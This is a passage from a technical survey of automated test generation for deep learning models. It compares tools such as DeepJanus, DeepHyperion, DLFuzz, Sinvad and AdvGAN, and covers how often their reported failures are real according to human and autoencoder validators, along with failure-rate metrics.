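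They also found that failed searches are useful, because the share of searches that succeed can reveal a weakness before the ordinary test set does. For each pair of digits, they ran 1,000 searches for an image that starts as one digit and that the model classifies as the other. When they deliberately mislabelled a growing share of the 0s and 1s in the training data, the success rate for that pair rose sooner than the model's error rate on the test set.

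Autoencoders tend to generate complex photographs badly, which may be why Sinvad produced black images on ImageNet in the comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) used a stronger image generator, BigGAN. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. BigGAN can generate an image of any requested class, so the seed is a new image whose label the tester already knows.

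The method, which later papers call Feature Perturbations, changes the outputs of the first six of the generator's 18 layers. These early layers control features such as an object's shape and position. The search uses gradients instead of evolving a population, so it is faster to guide but needs access to the model's internals. Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study still lists it as black-box.

Dunn and colleagues tested the method on faults they had planted. For example, they trained one network to call a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. They then generated 200 tests for each of eight such networks and checked by eye whether the feature the network relied on had changed. The sky changed in 67 percent of the tests that turned a palace into a castle and in 73 percent of those in the other direction. Results for the other faults ranged from 9 to 94 percent. For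 a network that relied on leaves to tell oranges from lemons, the leaves changed in 69 percent of tests that started from an orange, but in only 11 percent of those that started from a lemon. The researchers suspect that BigGAN rarely draws lemons with leaves, so tests can miss a fault if the generator rarely produces the feature that would reveal it.

Dunn and colleagues also ran the tests on two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. These networks classified 53 and 56 percent of ordinary pixel-based tests correctly, but only 24 and 27 percent of the tests from Feature Perturbations. The researchers conclude that the two methods reveal different faults. This is plausible, but Feature Perturbations also made much larger changes than the pixel-based method, and in earlier experiments people thought that about a fifth of such images no longer showed the original class. Both would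 lower the networks' scores even if the faults were the same.

DeepJanus, introduced by Riccio and Tonella in 2020, searches structured descriptions of test inputs. It converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves, moves one of the points that define them, and draws the result as a new image. If the moves are small, the strokes stay smooth, as in handwriting. It describes a road as a line through points 25 metres apart and rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square. The description covered only the road's shape, and the simulated weather was always clear, so the search could not have found a failure caused by fog. Such a description would also be much harder to write for photographs of dogs.

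### Balancing two objectives

A tester may want both a low margin and a small change to the seed. The tester can add the two objectives with a weight, as DeepXplore does with its coverage term, but must then choose the weight. NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, needs no weight because it ranks candidates by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

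| Candidate | Margin | Change from seed |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.4 | 8 |
| Q | −0.1 | 5 |
| R | 0.2 | 3 |
| S | 0.3 | 6 |
| T | 0.8 | 1 |

Q dominates S because it has a lower margin and a smaller change. Nothing dominates P, Q, R or T, because among them a lower margin always comes with a larger change. These four form the first Pareto front, and S belongs to the second. NSGA-II fills the next generation with the first front, then the second, and so on.

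If there are only three places, it has to choose within the first front. It prefers candidates with more empty space around them:

crowding distance = sum over the objectives of (gap between the candidate's two neighbours ÷ range of the front)

P and T are at the ends of the front, so the search always keeps them. Q's neighbours, P and R, differ in margin by 0.6 out of a range of 1.2 and in number of changes by 5 out of a range of 7. This gives Q a crowding distance of 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21. R's is larger, at 0.75 + 0.57 = 1.32, so the search keeps R and drops Q.

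Q makes the model fail, while the model still classifies R and T correctly. NSGA-II therefore preserves a range of trade-offs, but not necessarily the most failures. A generator that uses it has to save useful tests separately.

The usual scores for such searches have the same limitation. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) lists hypervolume, which measures how much space the front covers; generational distance, which measures how far the front is from a reference front; and spread, which measures how well the front's members are distributed. A search can score well on all of these and still find few failures.

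### Pairs on either side of the frontier

DeepJanus uses a modified version of NSGA-II to search for pairs of similar inputs, where the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella call the line between correct and wrong behaviour the frontier. Each pair starts as two copies of a seed, one of them mutated, and later mutations change one member at a time. The first objective, which the search minimises, measures how close the pair is to the frontier:

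closeness = product of the two members' fitness values, if this is positive; otherwise −1

If the two members have margins of 0.5 and 0.2, their closeness is the product, 0.10. If a mutation lowers the second margin to −0.1, the product becomes negative and the pair gets the best possible score, −1. Two failing inputs, with margins of −0.2 and −0.1, have a positive product, so they do not count as a frontier pair.

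The second objective, which the search maximises, rewards pairs that differ from earlier finds but have similar members:

quality = distance to the nearest saved pair − k × distance between the two members

DeepJanus saves frontier pairs in an archive. If a new pair is very close to a saved one, it keeps only the pair whose members are more similar to each other. It also regularly replaces some of its worst candidates with new ones, preferably from seeds that have not yet produced a saved pair. This helps keep the search from staying stuck.

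Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on a good digit classifier (99.1 percent accuracy) and a poor one (84.3 percent). They then paired failing images from the two classifiers, and two people judged which image in each pair was easier to read. Both chose the poor classifier's image in 77 pairs and the good classifier's in 4, and they disagreed on 19. The good classifier mostly failed on digits that were also hard for people to read, some of which no longer matched their original label.

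A similar pattern appeared with two versions of a self-driving car in a simulator, one trained on 30 varied roads and the other on a single winding road. The better car left its lane on 142 of the roads in its frontier pairs, but only one of these met American design guidelines for how tight a bend may be. The weaker car failed on 229 roads, of which 56 met the guidelines. Counting failures alone would have shown a much smaller difference.

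A simpler measure separated the models less well than people's judgements of the failing images did. Riccio and Tonella calculated the average distance between the failing images and a standard 5 from a computer font, expecting a better model to tolerate larger changes. The distance was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one, a statistically significant difference of less than 3 percent. For the roads on which the cars failed, the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. DLFuzz's failing digits showed no significant difference between the two classifiers either.

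### A map of failures

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) designed *DeepHyperion* to show which kinds of input cause failures. It fills a grid in which each axis is a feature people can understand. For digits, the axes might be stroke boldness and tilt. Each cell holds the input with the lowest fitness the search has found for that combination of features.

The program starts by placing a varied set of seeds on the map. It then picks a filled cell at random, mutates its input, measures the new input's features and fitness, and finds the cell where it belongs. If that cell is empty, the program adds the new input. Otherwise, the new input replaces the existing one only if the new input has lower fitness. For example, mutating a thin, upright 5 with a margin of 0.15 might produce a bold 5 with a margin of 0.40. The bold 5 is further from failing than its parent, but the program keeps it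 if its cell is empty. Later mutations can then explore bold digits, which an ordinary search would have discarded.

People have to choose the features. Three of the researchers labelled 630 digits and proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each feature. Counting bright pixels worked for boldness, with a correlation of 0.67. They dropped smoothness because the best correlation was 0.05.

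DeepHyperion, DeepJanus and DLFuzz had the same time budget of one hour per run for digits and ten hours per run for roads. DeepHyperion's results depend on which pair of features defined its map.

| Average failures per run | DeepHyperion | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Roads | 140 to 213 | 5 | Cannot change roads |

DeepHyperion also found failures in more cells of the map. On roads, with two features that describe how the car drives, it found failures in an average of 53 cells, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. Both comparisons are somewhat biased towards DeepHyperion, because DeepJanus discards frontier pairs that resemble each other and so always reports few failures, while DeepHyperion is designed to fill the cells that the researchers counted.

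The map is useful even without these comparisons. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked cells where more than 80 percent of the generated inputs caused failures, provided the cell had enough inputs to be fairly sure of the rate. Thin digits that leaned to the left were one such group, so a developer would know to add more of them to the training data.

The road maps were less helpful. The clearest region of failures contained roads on which the car drove near the edge of its lane and steered erratically. But driving near the edge is almost the same as leaving the lane, so this mostly describes the failure. A map based only on the road's shape, measured by the number of turns and the sharpest bend, had no region where failures were that likely.

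### Search compared with random sampling

A search can look effective simply because it tries many inputs. For digits, DeepJanus was set to use a population of 100 over 4,000 generations, or about 400,000 new candidates. If only one in 10,000 random variants made the model fail, testing 400,000 of them would reveal about 40 failures. To show that the fitness function helps, researchers therefore need a comparison run that tests the same number of random variants. The experiments with DeepJanus and DeepHyperion compared them only with other generators.

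Search has mostly outperformed random sampling in published comparisons, but there are few of them. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) tested an automated driving system from industry. Random search found 28 distinct failing tests on average. NSGA-II found 69 when decision trees predicted where failures were likely, and 93 when a support vector machine did. On a different task, finding the best trade-offs between damage to the model's performance and similarity to the seed, *TESTNAV* (2026) scored 0.704 and random search scored 0.510.

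Random sampling can also do well. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, built a generator called MuL2 that adds random changes of a fixed L2 size to correctly classified images. It has no fitness function and learns nothing from earlier results. They chose to test only changes of the maximum permitted size, because larger changes cause more errors. This turned out to matter little. With 784 pixels and a maximum distance of 4, about 86 percent of all permitted images are more than 3.99 from the seed anyway:

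1 − (3.99 ÷ 4)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.86

In two hours, MuL2 found 10,798 failures in LeNet-1 using only the largest changes and 10,665 using changes of any permitted size.

MuL2 also found more failures in equal time than DeepConcolic, which analyses the network's calculations, and DeepRover, an adversarial attack. The comparison with DeepRover is somewhat unfair, because an attack stops at the first failure for each seed. Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with DeepHunter by counting how many different pairs of classes the model confused. MuL2 found fewer pairs than DeepHunter when it could change images by a distance of 9, and more at 9.5. None of these tools is an evolutionary generator like DeepJanus, so the results do not show whether evolutionary search is worth the computing time it needs.

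Whether a guided search beats random sampling probably depends on how rare failures are and how long each test takes. If 2 percent of random variants fail, random sampling needs 50 runs per failure on average, and a search has little room to improve on that. If one in a million fails, random sampling will rarely find a failure, and even a rough fitness function could help a great deal. The time a search spends choosing candidates is negligible when each test is a driving simulation of several minutes, but not when a small classifier answers in milliseconds. This is consistent with search's clearest win, which was on a driving system, though one case is not much evidence. It is still unclear whether search does better than random sampling on image classifiers.

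### Newer generators

Recent work has tried to reduce manual preparation and the number of model runs. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents several successors to DeepHyperion. DeepHyperion-CS more often selects inputs whose earlier mutations helped fill the map. DeepAtash searches for failures with features that the tester specifies, such as a kind of road that was rare in the training data. One version uses a second model to predict the outcome of a simulation, so it can skip unpromising roads. DeepTheia extracts the features automatically and makes its images with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many current image generators.

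Search has also spread to other inputs, including the questions that *EMBERS* evolves for deep research systems.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) introduced Detect, which changes one feature of an image at a time. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 adjustable internal numbers, many of which control a single visible feature such as the shape of the eyebrows. Detect uses gradients to find the numbers that most affect the tested model, then changes each of these separately. A vision-language model classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the score of a classifier for glasses drops by at least 40 percent when only the eyebrows change, Detect reports that the classifier relies on the wrong feature, even if its answer is still correct.

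Two classifiers that detected glasses with over 99 percent accuracy differed considerably on this test. Of the features that strongly affected the classifier's score, 65 percent were relevant to glasses for one classifier and only 41 percent for the other. This difference was almost invisible on the ordinary test set.

The researchers also compared Detect with Mimicry, which evolves a population of blends between images of different classes. On the glasses task, Detect took about 1.3 seconds and Mimicry 97, and Detect's images were closer to both their seeds and the decision boundary. On cars, Detect was again faster, but Mimicry got closer to the boundary.

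Detect's speed depends on access to gradients. In a separate measurement on faces, finding the influential numbers took 5.8 seconds with gradients and 140 seconds without them, which is longer than Mimicry's entire search. The 5.8-second result suggests that the 1.3-second figure excludes this step.

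## Checking that a reported failure is real

Most test generators give a changed input its seed's label without checking that the label still fits. If a search turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 9, the generator records a failure when the model correctly answers 9. If the search turns the 5 into grey static, any digit the model answers is wrong, because static is not a digit.

A reported failure is spurious if the input no longer belongs to the task or if its correct answer has changed. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. An ordinary program can check for invalid inputs; a square-root function, for example, can reject negative numbers. But a neural network accepts any image of the right size, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

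Validity is also different from realism. Suppose a generator starts from a photograph of a dog, and an animal classifier answers "cat" to each of these images:

| New image | Valid? | Still a dog? | Realistic? | Is the failure real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog with green fur | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A convincing cat | Yes | No | Yes | No, the model is right |
| A convincing car | No | No | Yes | No, the task has no answer for it |
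| Grey static | No | No | No | No, for the same reason |

Ratings of realism don't show whether a failure is real, because an image can look realistic and no longer match its label. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), for example, people rated a new generator's images up to 90 percent more realistic than those of existing methods, but the ratings don't show how many of the images still matched their labels. Realism still matters because a model may never be given an unrealistic image, such as one of a green dog, in use.

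Even if a generator rarely changes the correct label of an input, those changes can produce most of the failures it reports. Suppose it makes 1,000 variants of handwritten digits, 50 of which now show a different digit, and the model reads 98 percent of all the variants correctly. The model misreads about 19 of the 950 unchanged digits, which are real failures. It also reads about 49 of the 50 changed digits correctly, but the generator counts these as failures because it checks against the original label. Only 19 of the 68 reported failures are real, or 28 percent. For a model that reads 90 percent correctly, 95 of 140 would be real, or 68 percent, so spurious failures make up a larger share of the reports when the model is more accurate.

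### Automated validators

People can check images by eye, but a generator may report thousands of failures. Automated validators try to do the job with a variational autoencoder, the pair of networks that Sinvad uses to compress an image into a list of numbers and draw it again. The tester trains the autoencoder on the same images as the model under test. It then redraws familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its copy suggests that the image is invalid:

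reconstruction error = average over all pixels of (original − copy)²

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the autoencoder redraws them as 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.01. If the background is grey instead of black, the pixels might be 0.4, 1, 1 and 0.4. An autoencoder trained only on black backgrounds might draw the same copy, and the error rises to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.03, the validator accepts the first image and rejects the second, although a person would see the same shape in both.

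The result depends heavily on the threshold, and the two best-known validators set it differently. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method that later papers call DAIV. Its autoencoder estimates how probable each image is, so a high score is good. To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset of images that clearly do not belong to the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier. The tester tries many thresholds on both datasets and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

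F-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall is the share of digits that the validator accepts. If the validator accepts 90 of 100 digits and 10 of 100 items of clothing at one threshold, precision, recall and the F-measure are all 0.90. Suppose that at a looser threshold it accepts 98 of the digits and 30 of the items of clothing. Recall rises to 0.98, but precision falls to 0.77 and the F-measure to 0.86, so the tester would choose the stricter threshold.

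SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, sets its threshold without a second dataset. It measures the reconstruction error on ordinary training images and fits the results with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The tester then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. At 1 percent, the threshold is the error that only one in a hundred ordinary images should exceed. This controls how many good images the validator rejects, but it does not measure how many bad ones the validator accepts.

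SelfOracle was also built for a different purpose, to detect when a self-driving car may be about to fail. In a driving simulator, its reconstruction error rose in unfamiliar conditions such as heavy rain at night, and it anticipated 77 percent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. A validator based on the same error would discard tests where the error is high. But a rainy road at night is a valid input if a person could still drive on it, so a strict threshold could remove some of the failures that a tester most wants to find.

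DAIV's threshold also has a weakness. Dola and colleagues applied the method to three generators, and it rejected an average of 42 percent of their tests. They then replaced the autoencoder with another image model, PixelCNN++, and set the threshold the same way. Both versions separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99, but judging slightly altered digits is evidently much harder. For one of the digit classifiers, the validator rejected less than 1 percent of DLFuzz's images with the autoencoder and 100 percent with PixelCNN++.

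Dola and colleagues added an autoencoder's validity score to DeepXplore's search objective. The search then found more than five times as many digit images that passed the validator. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check its results, so it is unclear how many more of the images people would have accepted as valid.

### What people saw in the images

In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella asked people whether the failures reported by test generators were real. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus on classifiers for MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Each generator produced 100 failures for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus could not run on ImageNet because it had no suitable description of photographs. The seeds were all images of the digit 5 for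 MNIST and SVHN, and of pizza for ImageNet.

The researchers recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Two assessors looked at each image and chose the class it showed or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". Each assessor also had to answer a control question with an obvious answer. If the two disagreed on whether an image was valid, the researchers left it out of the results.

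In the table, "valid" is a share of the images on which the assessors agreed, and "kept label" is a share of the valid ones. The last column is the product of the two, which is the share of reported failures that were real.

| Dataset and generator | Assessors agreed | Valid | Kept label | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST: DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
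| MNIST: Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST: Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST: DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN: DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN: DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN: Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN: Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN: DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet: DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
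| ImageNet: DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet: Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet: Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. On MNIST, people could read nearly every image from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, but more than 40% of those images no longer showed a 5.

The causes differ between generators. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some seeds almost completely white or black. DeepJanus drew the colourful house numbers as black-and-white outlines, because it describes a digit only by the shape of its strokes. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it lets the image model's internal numbers leave the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations keeps them within that range and did better on house numbers and photographs. It still changed the label of about half its valid digits,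 so limiting the internal numbers is not enough to preserve labels.

DLFuzz has the best results overall, mainly because it only adds faint noise to existing images. This is also its limitation, as Riccio and Tonella consider such noise more relevant to security than to ordinary use. They suggest using an image model to make new seeds, filtering the seeds with a validator, and only then applying small pixel changes.

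### Correcting a failure count

A tester who has a sample of human judgements can correct a reported total:

real failures ≈ reported failures × share valid × share of valid inputs that kept their label

For Sinvad on house numbers, the assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of them valid (about 90 percent). Only 6 of the valid images (9 percent) still showed a 5, so about 8 percent of the 74 were real failures. For DLFuzz on MNIST, the assessors agreed on 99 images and judged all of them valid. Of these, 98 still showed a 5, so about 99 percent were real failures. If both experiments reported the same number of failures, far more of DLFuzz's would be real.

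The correction depends on both the generator and the dataset, since the share of DLFuzz's reported failures that were real fell to 48 percent on the house-number dataset. The correction can also reverse a ranking, because on that dataset Sinvad would have to report about six times as many failures as DLFuzz to have found the same number of real ones.

The 26 discarded images make Sinvad's figure less certain. The share of real failures among all 100 images could be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the discarded images was a real failure, to 32 percent, if all of them were. The lower end is more plausible, because people can hardly label an image with confidence if one of two assessors rejected it. Chance adds to the uncertainty, since with 6 real failures in 74 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 17 percent. On ImageNet, the assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's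 images and judged 6 valid, so the true share of valid images could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. The results for 5s and pizzas also may not hold for other classes.

The correction may exclude a few real failures. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the model answers 7, the model is still wrong, though not in the way the generator reported. Relabelling such images would recover these errors.

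Many comparisons of generators do not include the human judgements needed to correct the reported failure rates. Mzoughi and colleagues, for example, did not measure whether people would still give an altered image its original label, so it is unknown how many of the failures behind AdvGAN's 99.1 percent rate on MNIST were real.

### Validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella also ran both validators on the images. They found that the validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time on average, and called this a good match. SelfOracle agreed with people about 7 percentage points more often than DAIV.

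The figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the images were valid. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88 percent of the time, averaged over the same generators and datasets, which is more often than either real validator did.

Counting the invalid images that the validators caught is more informative. People agreed that 95 images were invalid, and DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29. Most of those rejected images were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, but the validators rejected almost every image in that set, including all 46 that people could read. Of the 65 invalid images outside that set, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle none.

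Riccio and Tonella explain this by noting that people judge what an image means, while an autoencoder responds to low-level features such as textures and backgrounds. MNIST digits have a purely black background, and DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 legible digits, apparently because of faint background noise. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoders learned to reconstruct almost anything, and both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

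Neither validator addresses changed labels at all. A neat 1 that began as a 5 looks just like the training data and passes.

A newer approach compares each image with its seed and asks people about the difficult cases. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) calculates 13 measures of similarity between the two images and trains a simple classifier on them. When the classifier is unsure, a person labels some of the remaining pairs and the classifier trains again. The researchers tested this on photographs of South Korean power equipment, which a company had edited to add rain, fog and snow. Experts checked that cracked insulators still looked cracked and sound ones still looked sound, so a valid image had to keep its label. They could also reject an image for unnatural lighting, so validity included some realism.

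With equal amounts of human labelling, this method averaged 97 percent accuracy and beat validators that used a single measure. This is much stronger evidence than the 78 percent, because only 54 percent of the power-equipment images were valid, so accepting every image would have been right only 54 percent of the time. But the researchers had discarded about 13 percent of those images because two labellers disagreed, and these were probably the hardest to judge.

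The method also needs many human labels. To reach 96 percent accuracy, it needed people to label 19.5 percent of the power-equipment images and 48.8 percent of a public set of small photographs. To reach 99 percent on the public set, it needed them to label 82.1 percent. These accuracies count the human labels as correct, so all the errors in the last case were among the 17.9 percent of images left to the classifier, which got about one in eighteen of them wrong.

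### Better image models

If poor image models cause spurious failures, better image models should reduce them. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* by running the same evolutionary search with a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model (which draws an image by gradually removing noise). They used 100 seeds per model and two mutation sizes, and 364 assessors judged the failures, with two assessors per image.

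The table shows the share of reported failures from the larger mutations that were valid and kept their label. Images on which the assessors disagreed count as reported failures but not as real ones, so this measure is stricter than the one in the 2022 study.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
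| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The diffusion model produced the most real failures on photographs and the fewest on digits. Better image models have therefore reduced the problem of false failures for complex images, but haven't solved it. On ImageNet, at least 94 percent of the diffusion model's failures were valid images, but nearly half of the valid images that started as teddy bears no longer counted as teddy bears. The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet come from very few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears.

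The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion model on photographs. That model, Stable Diffusion, was already trained on other images, and the researchers fine-tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizzas. The GAN for ImageNet had to cover all 1,000 classes.

Across the whole experiment, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations make images less valid or change more labels. On house numbers, however, larger mutations raised the diffusion model's reported failures from 66 to 95, while the number of real failures fell from 15 to 4.

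Results are also mixed for StyleGAN, the image generator that Detect uses. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), people could assign a class to 97 percent of the MNIST images from Mimicry, which also uses StyleGAN, and 79 percent of those from Sinvad. On ImageNet, the figure was 71 percent for both. Validity rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Sinvad's rate was 100 percent in Riccio and Tonella's study, rather than 79 percent, perhaps partly because they dropped disputed images.

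A tester can also make the image model more cautious. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved StyleGAN's internal numbers towards their average before drawing each image:

new numbers = average + ψ × (old numbers − average)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. Lowering ψ to 0.6 raised the share of images that people accepted from 44 to 80 percent on MNIST and from 52 to 68 percent on CIFAR-10. However, the accepted images also became more alike. With only 25 images per setting, the exact percentages are uncertain.

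### The cost of fewer spurious failures

Diffusion models are slow to generate images. In the experiments by Maryam and colleagues, drawing one CIFAR-10 image took 1.9 seconds with the diffusion model and 1.7 milliseconds with the GAN. Each round of the search draws 25 images. With the larger mutations, a search took about 14 rounds on average with the diffusion model and 26 with the GAN, so the drawing time per reported failure was roughly 11 minutes for the diffusion model and 1 second for the GAN. After correction for spurious failures, the time per real failure was about 26 minutes for the diffusion model and 15 seconds for the GAN.

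The GAN for ImageNet took 15 days to train, while tuning the diffusion model took half an hour because most of its training had already been done.

People had to check about 14 of the GAN's reported CIFAR-10 failures to find a real one, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's. For digits, the simpler models are faster and more accurate, so there is no reason to use diffusion. For photographs, diffusion's extra computation is easiest to justify when checking requires an expert, as it did for the cracked insulators.

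## Failure rates, test budgets and fair comparison

Even if every reported failure is real, a tester cannot compare two counts without knowing how many seeds and inputs each generator used and how long it ran. Three scores take account of this:

seed failure rate = seeds with at least one failing input ÷ all seeds

input failure rate = failing inputs ÷ all generated inputs

failures per hour = failing inputs ÷ hours of testing

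Some papers call the first the defect detection rate and the second the attack success rate. The scores can disagree completely. Suppose two generators each make 20 variants of the same 100 seeds, or 2,000 inputs:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds with a failure | 90 | 10 |
| Failures from each of those seeds | 1 | 20 |
| Seed failure rate | 90% | 10% |
| Input failure rate | 90 ÷ 2,000 = 4.5% | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
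| Testing time | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Failures per hour | 30 | 400 |

Generator A made the model fail on at least one variant of almost every seed, though 95.5 percent of its inputs passed. Generator B found more than twice as many failures in a sixth of the time, but they all came from ten seeds and may be repeats of a few faults. The seed failure rate better indicates how widespread a model's weaknesses are. The input failure rate measures the share of testing effort that produced failures.

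If a generator makes the same number of variants for every seed, its input failure rate cannot exceed its seed failure rate. With one variant per seed, the two are equal.

The seed failure rate also rises with the number of variants. If each variant had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, 64 percent of seeds would fail with 20 variants (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.4 percent with 100, while the input failure rate would stay at about 5 percent. This limits comparisons in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which introduces LATTE, a generator that moves a seed's latent numbers partway towards those of an image from another class. With a stated budget of 10,000 tests per seed, LATTE made 100 percent of seeds fail on every model and its rival Mimicry 98 or 99 percent, so the seed failure rate could barely distinguish them.

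### How DeepFault and AdvGAN work

DeepFault begins by looking for units that may be responsible for a model's errors. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, borrowed the idea from tools that locate bugs in ordinary programs by checking which lines run mostly in failed tests. They run the model on a labelled test set and count how often each unit is active when the answer is right and when it is wrong. One of their three formulas, called Tarantula, is:

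suspicion = w ÷ (w + r)

Here w is the share of wrong answers for which the unit was active, and r is the same share for right answers. If a unit was active for 15 of 20 wrong answers and 196 of 980 right ones, w is 0.75, r is 0.20 and the suspicion is 0.79. A unit that is active for the same share of wrong and right answers scores 0.5.

DeepFault then takes a correctly classified seed and uses gradients to change its pixels so that the most suspicious units become more active. A step size and an L-infinity limit, both set for each dataset, keep the change small. DeepFault makes one new image per seed and does not check along the way whether the model has failed.

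A suspicious unit may not cause the errors, since it could just respond to features common in difficult images. The scores are also based on few errors when the model is accurate. A digit classifier with 99 percent accuracy misclassifies only about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

AdvGAN instead trains a network to produce the changes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained it to minimise this sum:

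fooling loss + α × realism loss + β × max(0, L2 size of the change − c)

The fooling loss is low when the tested model gives the intended wrong answer. The realism loss is low when another network, called a discriminator, cannot distinguish the changed image from a real one. The last term is zero until the change exceeds a chosen size c. After training, the generator can change any new image in a single step, without a search or further access to the tested model.

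Mzoughi and colleagues classify AdvGAN as black-box, but its basic version needs the tested model's gradients during training. For models whose internals are private, Xiao and colleagues first trained a copy on the model's outputs. AdvGAN succeeded on 30.7 percent of attempts against one digit classifier when they made the copy once, and on 93.4 percent when they kept querying the classifier and updating the copy. Both versions that use a copy are black-box, so generators with that label may still have different access to the tested model.

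### Four generators on three datasets

Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepFault and AdvGAN with DeepHunter and Sinvad. For each dataset, all four ran at default settings on the same ten non-overlapping batches of 100 correctly classified seeds.

In the table, perceptual distance is a score called LPIPS, which compares another image classifier's internal responses to the seed and the changed image. A lower score means the images are more alike. The size of change is based on L2 distance, with its standard deviation in brackets.

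| Dataset and generator | Seeds failing | Inputs failing | Perceptual distance | Size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.24% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.15 |
| MNIST: DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.017) | 0.178 |
| MNIST: AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.6 |
| MNIST: Sinvad | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.6 |
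| CIFAR-10: DeepHunter | 72.04% | 5.97% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.34 |
| CIFAR-10: DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10: AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10: Sinvad | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87.0 |
| ImageNet-1K: DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
| ImageNet-1K: DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.3) | 743.35 |
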